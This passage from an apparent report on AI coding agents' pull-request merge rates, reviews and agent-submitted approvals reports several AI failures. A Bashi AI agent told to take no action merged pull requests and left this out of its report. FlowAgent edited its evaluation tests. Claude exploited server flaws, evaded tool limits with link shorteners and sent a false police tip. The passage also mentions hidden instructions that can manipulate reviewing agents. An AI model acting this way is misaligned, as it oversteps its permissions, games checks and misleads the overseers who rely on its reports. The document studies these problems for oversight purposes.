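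Developers also give the agents different work. Bug fixes make up 40% of Copilot's pull requests in the larger dataset and 20% of Codex's. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) compared the agents separately on each type of task and found that none was best on every type. But the mix of tasks doesn't explain Codex's lead over Copilot, because on bug fixes alone Codex's rate was 82% and Copilot's was 42%.

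The timing of the pull request may be part of the explanation. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) found that Copilot's changes to infrastructure code merged 87% of the time when a developer submitted them and 70% of the time when Copilot opened the pull request itself. A developer who sees the work first can discard a bad attempt before it becomes a pull request, which raises the merge rate in the same way as abstention.

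A low merge rate doesn't necessarily mean bad code either. Ehsani and colleagues examined why a sample of 600 pull requests had been rejected. In 38% of cases, no person had engaged with the pull request. Another 23% duplicated other work, and 17% failed automated checks. Reviewers had identified wrong or incomplete code in only 34 cases (6%). *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) found that bug fixes most often went unmerged because tests failed or the same issue had already been fixed. Meta's engineers had also often declined patches because the issue had already been fixed.

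### Who merges and who reviews

In the company reports, an engineer decided whether to accept each patch. On GitHub, the account that opened a pull request can often merge it as well. Yoshioka and colleagues found that, among merged pull requests, the submitter had done the merging for 77.5% of those by agents and 57.6% of those by humans. A developer who gives a task to an agent and then merges the result may have read all of the code or none of it. The account name also may not identify who made the decision. *Who Approved This?*, a case study of a private company, points out that the author field identifies only the account that opened the pull request.

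Review records are incomplete, so a pull request without one may still have been checked. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the five agents and found review records for 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of Codex's. Codex's pull requests usually come from the developer's own account, so a developer who reads the code in Codex, opens the pull request and merges it leaves no review record. When Copilot opens a pull request from its own account, the same developer's comments count as a review by someone else. Colleagues may also discuss a change outside the repository, in a chat or a call.

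Among pull requests with review records, Copilot's received the most human reviews, averaging 3.6 each. Claude Code's waited longest for a first review, with a median of 12.6 hours compared with 1 to 4 for the others. Claude Code's pull requests were much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines, so reviewers may have delayed reviewing them. The dataset has no review records for people's pull requests, so Kraishan could not test whether agents' work gets less scrutiny.

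Some projects seem to choose what to check. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some changes without review. These projects merged 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed, 41% of their refactorings (changes to the structure of code that should not alter its behaviour) and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. The share of projects that merge all agent work unreviewed has also fallen steadily. Skipping review of tests may create more work than it saves, though, because an unread test becomes part of the oracle (the standard for judging correctness) for every later patch.

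### Changes to code and deployment together

A pull request especially deserves a second reader when it changes both a program and how that program is tested. For example, an agent might add bank debits to the shop's program and also edit the file that tells the server which tests to run. If the edit drops a test that would have failed, the server reports success. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025 that changed both the application and the infrastructure that builds, tests or deploys it. Between 72% and 77% of the agents' changes of this kind touched the automated build and test process.

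Each such change was paired with one that touched only application code. For agents, both changes in a pair came from the same agent, were in the same kind of codebase and the same language, and touched a similar number of application files. The table gives the share that merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author. The two datasets are AIDev and MOSAIC-3M.

| Author and dataset | Pairs | Application code only | Application and infrastructure |
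|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

The 43% and 56% figures show only that nobody else left a written trace on these changes, though Soualhi and Suleiman describe them as bypassing human inspection. The figures are still worrying because the changes typically merged in about half an hour, and a passing check is weak evidence when the change may have altered the check. FlowAgent had created the same problem at Google by editing the tests used to evaluate it.

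The paper presents its study as causal, but its two datasets give different results for the effect of touching infrastructure. In AIDev, agents' changes were slightly less likely to merge without a trace if they touched infrastructure. In MOSAIC-3M they were more likely to, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.052). The results for delays also differ. The paper's headline delay of 13 hours is the gap between AIDev's median merge times, which were 3.5 hours for application changes and 16.6 hours for mixed ones. But the median difference within pairs was only about 50 minutes, and MOSAIC-3M showed no significant delay.

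A more consistent result is that, among contributors outside the project, people's merged pull requests were reviewed more often (82.7%) than agents' (63.6%). The gap remained after adjustments for size, tests and the project's popularity. Outsiders can't normally merge their own work, so self-merging is an unlikely explanation. But an agent's account may look like an outsider's even when a maintainer gave it the task and watched the result. The adjustments also don't compare people and agents within the same project, so the gap may exist because projects with relaxed review use more agents.

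### Agents and people in the same project

Barrak and colleagues studied 349,156 pull requests for infrastructure code. In many of them, the only sign of an agent was a trace in the commits. These undisclosed agent changes outnumbered the disclosed ones 2.6 to 1. A dataset that relies on what pull requests declare will miss many of the undisclosed changes and may count them as human.

| Who made the change | Merged, all projects | Difference from people in the same project |
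|---|---|---|
| People | 78.9% | |
| Undisclosed agents | 87.4% | 4.0 percentage points lower |
| Disclosed agents | 76.3% | 10.4 percentage points lower |

Undisclosed agents' pull requests are merged more often than people's overall, but less often than people's in the same project. The overall rate is higher because these agents work mostly in projects with high merge rates, where people's own pull requests merged 86.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% elsewhere. Among 211,985 pull requests whose type of change could be classified, undisclosed agents' merge rate was 2.1 percentage points below that of people in the same project, and disclosed agents' was 8.4 points below. Adjusting for the type of change altered neither gap.

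*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a stricter comparison that also holds the developer constant. In that study, Claude Code's pull requests were merged less often than human-written ones from the same developers and projects. Together, these results make it fairly likely that projects accepted agents' changes somewhat less often than people's in 2025.

Disclosed agents fared worse than undisclosed ones, as Repairnator's team would have expected, but the label may not be the cause. A developer who submits an agent's work under their own name has probably checked it first. Barrak and colleagues read 60 refused agent pull requests from the types of change that agents had most trouble merging. Only 4 closures explicitly concerned an agent having done the work, and they could find no reason for 27.

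### After the merge

The companies that published acceptance rates for language-model patches didn't publish how many accepted patches later failed. Public repositories can provide some of this data, although researchers have to infer a failure from what developers later did to the code.

Kraishan followed merged changes for 90 days. The study looked at later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, and counted a reversion if a commit message indicated one:

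| Author | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differ significantly from people. The method may count the reversal of an unrelated change to the same frequently edited file, and it misses code that someone rewrote without reverting it. The people's changes come from 810 projects, while most of the agents' changes come from other projects, so the table has the same weakness as the raw merge rates.

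The results on code quality also need care, because they depend on the size of the changes. Agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to contain a suspicious security pattern, such as a password written into the code (2.9% compared with 4.6%). Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its changes were larger and so had more lines in which a pattern could appear. In the maintenance results, dividing by size favours Claude Code. It had a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people, but its median change was more than nine times as long, and its undivided count of follow-up commits was only negligibly lower than people's.

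Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied the designs of five such studies to one dataset. When they used Kraishan's measure of follow-up commits and allowed for differences between repositories, no agent differed significantly from people.

They also tracked how long 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests stayed unchanged, analyzing the data in 88 ways. Code from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, mostly Copilot's, lasted longer than people's code in 24 of 44 analyses and less time in one. For Devin, 40 of 44 analyses found no difference. A single pull request contained 42% of Devin's lines, so the result could depend on whether they counted lines or pull requests. Only 31 repositories had both Devin's code and people's, too few to detect anything but a very large difference within projects.

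Developers change code for reasons other than fixing defects, such as adding a feature, so Rahman and colleagues also classified why developers had made the changes. After they corrected for classification errors, about one in four changes fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the original code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues likewise found that agents' merged changes were no more likely than people's to introduce bugs.

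*Who Finishes the Job?* is less favourable to agents. It counts a follow-up only if a later pull request fixes a problem the first one introduced, which is closer to a count of wrong patches. Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merges needed such a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for people's.

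That ratio may be too high. The researchers looked for fixes only in their dataset, which includes just a sample of the pull requests people wrote. Since people make most of the fixes to human code, the search probably missed more fixes to human code than to agents' code.

The same gap affects the finding that agents made 69.6% of the fixes to their own merges. Rahman and colleagues counted all later changes to agents' code, not just fixes, and found that people made 87.7% of them. They think this broader count is the main reason the two studies differ. A company planning its staffing should probably rely more on the 87.7% figure, because its engineers will have to maintain the code as well as fix its first bugs.

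In *Who Finishes the Job?*, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits as another in the same repository had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Ahmed and colleagues had seen something similar on SWE-bench, where patches that passed only after repeated revision were usually wrong. Many commits or revisions may be a reason for reviewers to read a change more closely before merging it, though harder tasks also take more commits.

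All these measures depend on somebody noticing the fault. The shop's null check reports no error, so it could stay in the code unchanged for months, until someone compared the settled invoices with the bank account.

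## When agents also review and approve

The companies that deployed repair tools left the final decision on each patch to a person. Some teams now let agents review, approve and merge changes. A change that nobody has read can then satisfy a rule meant to involve two people. One startup's records from the autumn of 2026 show how hard it can be to find out afterwards whether anyone read a change.

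### Approvals at a startup

*Who Approved This?* covers twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London company that builds credit-analysis software for lenders. Its engineering team consisted of two software engineers and a technical lead. The lead, who wrote the paper, ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at the same time. Some sessions wrote code, one reviewed pull requests and submitted approvals, and another coordinated the work and ran the merges. The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. The paper links 657 of them (84%) to agents, partly by inference.

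Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. The audit criteria expect a company to authorise, test and approve its changes. They don't prescribe a second reviewer, but Bashi AI chose to rely on one. Each change to the main branch, from which the company makes its releases, needed a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. Enforcement lapsed at times before 3 October. In the final period, which began that day, all 263 merges into the main branch followed the rule, excluding routine updates by a bot.

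| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The lead's, used by agents | 185 |
| An engineer's | An engineer's | 7 |
| The lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's, with signs of an agent's work | 57 |
| The lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's, without such signs | 14 |

The last two rows add up to 71 merges (27%) whose only approval was submitted by an agent. In 57 of them, an agent had also worked on the change, yet GitHub's record looks like one colleague checking another's work. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached the live product.

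The other 192 merges don't prove that a person read the code either. One of the two engineers told the lead that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post. Both engineers were asked to rate the statement that they read and understood every changed line. This engineer gave it 3 out of 5 and the other gave it 4.

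### Why nobody can tell who decided

GitHub records the account, code revision, and time of each approval. Bashi AI's agents had no accounts of their own, so the lead's agents used the lead's login, and GitHub's records don't show whether the lead or an agent submitted an approval. Saved session transcripts provide some of the missing information. From 28 September, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests, excluding routine bot updates, and an agent submitted every one of those approvals.

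But the agent that submitted an approval hadn't always made the decision. In some cases the lead had already decided and the agent only passed the decision on. In others the lead left the decision to an agent that had instructions to look for faults. GitHub's record is identical in both cases, and the lead kept no note of which was which, so an auditor could never establish whether a person had considered any particular one of the 71 merged changes.

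A reviewer's conditions can also be lost when an approval is recorded. One engineer approved two agent-built changes on condition that the team fix a figure that would otherwise be mistaken for a valid one. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged the changes without the fix.

Both engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or boundary values. One found a test that had passed in the automated checks but failed three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. Reviews that only confirmed what the automated checks had already shown added little, and the record doesn't show which reviews were of which kind.

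### Lessons on identity, credentials and evidence

The paper recommends giving each agent its own account and letting only people approve changes. Separate accounts aren't enough on GitHub, because the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. A team can address this with a list of code owners, who must approve changes to a given file. If the list names only people, agents can still comment, but their approvals don't meet the requirement. An agent's note that a person made a decision isn't independent evidence, since the agent could have written it without asking anyone.

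The next recommendation is that an agent shouldn't hold a login that can change a rule the agent has to follow. The lead's login could approve changes, merge them and edit the approval rule itself. That much power in one account would be a weakness in any company, but agents made using that power quick and routine.

The evidence also has to match the code that was merged. An approval of an earlier revision doesn't cover later edits, and a test that passes after the merge can't justify the merge. The lead wrote a script that checks both points for every merge, using records GitHub already keeps. It needed only about a thousand requests to GitHub to cover all 786 pull requests, so a company could run such a check regularly. The paper advises reviewers to request changes instead of approving when their approval would depend on a condition.

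Most of this advice is untested. Only one of the eight items on the paper's checklist was in place during the study, and agents were still using the lead's account three days after it ended. The final period lasted only two weeks, no auditor has assessed the evidence, and the engineers who answered the survey report to the person who wrote it up, so the 27% is a poor guide to other companies. But the underlying problem can arise wherever agents work through people's accounts.

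### What GitHub and Anthropic let agents approve

GitHub's review agent, Copilot, approves pull requests under its own name. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced the feature as a public preview in September. Every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the change is ready, but that opinion doesn't count towards the approvals a project requires. Administrators can let Copilot submit an approval that does count, and can restrict this to certain files. The setting is off by default. If someone adds new commits, Copilot's approval lapses, as a person's would.

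A stricter rule covers code that Copilot writes. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who asks Copilot for a change can't give one of the required approvals for it, so another reviewer has to approve it. This stops one person from both requesting and approving a change. But GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can also automatically review pull requests from bots, including those from its own coding agent, and the September announcement doesn't exclude these pull requests from Copilot's approvals. Administrators who turn approvals on should therefore check whether Copilot could be the other reviewer for a change it wrote.

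Anthropic has moved some reviews from people to agents. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described a team of agents that reviewed nearly every pull request at the company. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%. The agents didn't approve pull requests, and Anthropic called approval "still a human call".

In a July interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar said that code owners still review every change to the core of the product by hand. Changes to sensitive parts, such as the model's standing instructions, also need an owner's approval. Claude does the whole review for changes to what Wu called the "outer layers".

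Wu said this had taken more than six months. At first people reviewed everything, and the team then stopped human review for particular files once the agents were catching every issue in them. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases for the review agents, so that later versions have to catch it. The team also runs its tests on each new model before switching to it.

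This approach is more careful than removing reviewers everywhere at once, and it uses evidence about each part of the code. But a team can only count issues that somebody has noticed. Once people stop reading a file, most new evidence about it comes from incidents, and a silent fault like the shop's null check might never cause one.

The number of changes makes full human review time-consuming. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. Spending ten minutes on each of 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or a full working day for 625 people. According to *Who Approved This?*, Anthropic's engineers review the intent of a change instead of every line, and the company now runs its automated tests between merge and deployment. A company that does this has to collect its evidence at deployment, because a merge no longer means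 that the tests have passed.

More agent review can also create unnecessary work. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that having agents look for faults is effective but can be "myopic". Skilled engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of a new system in response to hypothetical concerns.

Anthropic's advice to customers also varies. Its *AI-Native SDLC playbook* recommends several layers of agent review, with human review reserved for regulated and critical code. One of its training courses describes a more cautious arrangement, in which an agent's findings neither approve nor block a change and a code owner must still approve it.

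### Amazon's response to outages

Amazon, by contrast, reportedly moved toward more human review. In early March 2026, its website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours, leaving customers unable to complete purchases. The company blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that a senior executive then asked staff to attend a normally optional meeting about recent failures. According to the briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

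It is less clear how much AI contributed to the failures. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the note as listing AI-assisted changes among other factors in a "trend of incidents". heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* relays a stronger claim from the Financial Times' unnamed sources that AI-generated changes triggered the problems. Amazon said its review of the website's availability was "part of normal business".

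Senior engineers probably know more about what else a change could break. But the rule works only if engineers declare that they used AI and senior staff have time to read the result. In public infrastructure code, undisclosed agent changes outnumbered disclosed ones. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that the rule adds work for a smaller staff, because Amazon had reportedly laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025.

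PC Gamer also notes that when people linked earlier outages to AI tools, Amazon tended to attribute them to access problems. If that's right, an extra sign-off on the code might not have prevented those outages. The reports give no figures on outages before and after the new rule, so they show how a large company reacted but not whether the rule worked.

### The argument for ending routine human review

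*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) argues that adding human reviewers is a dead end. Monperrus also worked on Repairnator, where he accepted that a person should vet each patch before proposing it. The paper contains no new experiment and supports three claims with earlier research.

First, agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply and quickly than people. He lists these purposes as finding defects, enforcing a consistent style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. An agent can read the whole file, its history and its tests, while a human reviewer often sees only the changed lines.

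Requiring people to review all the code that agents write doesn't work. The code usually looks right and the tests pass, so reviewers approve it without much scrutiny. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, so the review queue grows and the reviews get worse.

Monperrus argues that human review of routine changes now takes more time than it is worth. He cites research from large organisations in which developers spent 10–15% of their working hours on review. He reasons that as agents catch more defects, fewer remain for people to find, but human review takes just as long.

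He concludes that an independent agent should review most changes, including ordinary features, bug fixes and dependency updates. People would step in when an agent is uncertain. He also reserves for them high-risk changes, new architectural choices, regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen.

The second claim has the most support, from the students who submitted wrong patches and the agent users who only skimmed summaries. But evidence that humans review poorly doesn't show that agents review well. Monperrus bases the first claim partly on high SWE-bench scores, which don't measure how well agents review patches.

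Monperrus's exception for requirements that no agent has seen may also cover many more cases than it appears to, because an agent may not realise that a requirement is missing. In Google's Test Sequencer case, neither the agent nor the judge had any reason to call a person. Under Monperrus's scheme, a change like that would probably go through as a routine bug fix.

### Shared errors, accountability and lost knowledge

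Monperrus discusses several objections and accepts that a reviewing agent may miss the faults that a related model tends to write. His main answer to missed defects is to use several independent agents, perhaps based on different models, and merge a change only if they all agree. For security, he suggests models that specialise in finding vulnerabilities.

Requiring several agents to approve a patch screens out more wrong patches if the agents make different mistakes. Suppose each agent accepts 45% of wrong patches, as the strongest model did at high effort in the trial by Shen and colleagues. If their errors were independent, three agents would all accept only about 9% of wrong patches (0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45). If they always made the same errors, they would still accept 45%. Requiring agreement can also mean rejecting more correct patches. If each agent wrongly rejected 6% of correct patches,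 at least one of three independent agents would reject about 17% of them.

A different model doesn't help if the missing fact isn't in anything the agents can read. *Who Approved This?* points out that a person who checks only the agents' findings has a similar problem, because they may never look at what the agents missed. The reviews the two engineers found useful brought in evidence from elsewhere. An agent could do some of this too, for example by running a change against real data, but someone has to give it the data and tell it what the right result is.

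Someone could also deliberately manipulate a reviewing agent by hiding instructions to it in a comment or other text in the code. Monperrus describes this as a new kind of attack that has no full solution. It is a particular concern for public projects, which accept changes from strangers.

He acknowledges that legal and organisational rules on accountability assume a named person made the decision, but he argues that ethical questions belong in the planning of software and the monitoring of its effects, not in the review of each change. That may be reasonable for a decision about what data an app should collect, but it doesn't settle who is accountable when one agent writes a faulty payment function and another approves it.

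The Bashi AI records suggest that a person's name on an approval isn't enough either. The lead's name was on all 71 approvals, but it can't show whether the lead exercised any judgment. Monperrus and the lead agree that agents need identities of their own, but Monperrus would let an agent's approval be enough for routine changes, while the lead would count only people's approvals wherever the rule is meant to ensure human judgment. A company could adopt either policy, but it should tell its auditors which one it uses.

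The loss of knowledge is a harder objection to answer. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft which concluded that code review rarely finds deep defects and is valuable mainly for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. This weakens the case for reading every line to find bugs, but a team that stops reviewing also gives up what may be the most useful part of review.

He expects agents to write explanations and keep documentation up to date, and he recommends pair programming and mentoring to replace the informal conversations. Explanations help only if people read them, and reading about a system is different from having to decide whether a change to it is safe. His plan also depends on people who can judge the hardest changes. They need to know the code, which some of Meta's reviewers didn't, and one way to learn it is by reviewing easier changes.

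### Actions that leave no patch

Even a perfect review of the patch can't undo what an agent did while it was working. Unlike Meta's repair agent, a general coding agent may be able to browse websites and use other people's services.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes such actions by Claude and groups them into four categories:

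- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and that it notified each agency involved. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one incident, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police. A spam filter stopped it before it reached detectives, according to the Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

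These cases came from evaluations and internal use, and Anthropic's categories don't measure how often ordinary coding work leads to such actions. A merge gate can't cover these actions. Submitting a form, for example, changes no source code, so a reviewer has nothing to read, and rejecting the agent's patch afterwards wouldn't withdraw the form. The link-shortening cases also show that limiting a tool doesn't always limit what an agent can reach with it.

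Written instructions don't reliably prevent unwanted actions either. At Bashi AI, the lead told one agent to do research, report back and take no action. The agent instead merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. It didn't mention this in its report, and the team found out from a routine query. Over the following weeks, the team wrote 45 standing corrections for later sessions to read. Software fully enforced only 3 of them and partly enforced 7. The other 35 were only written instructions.
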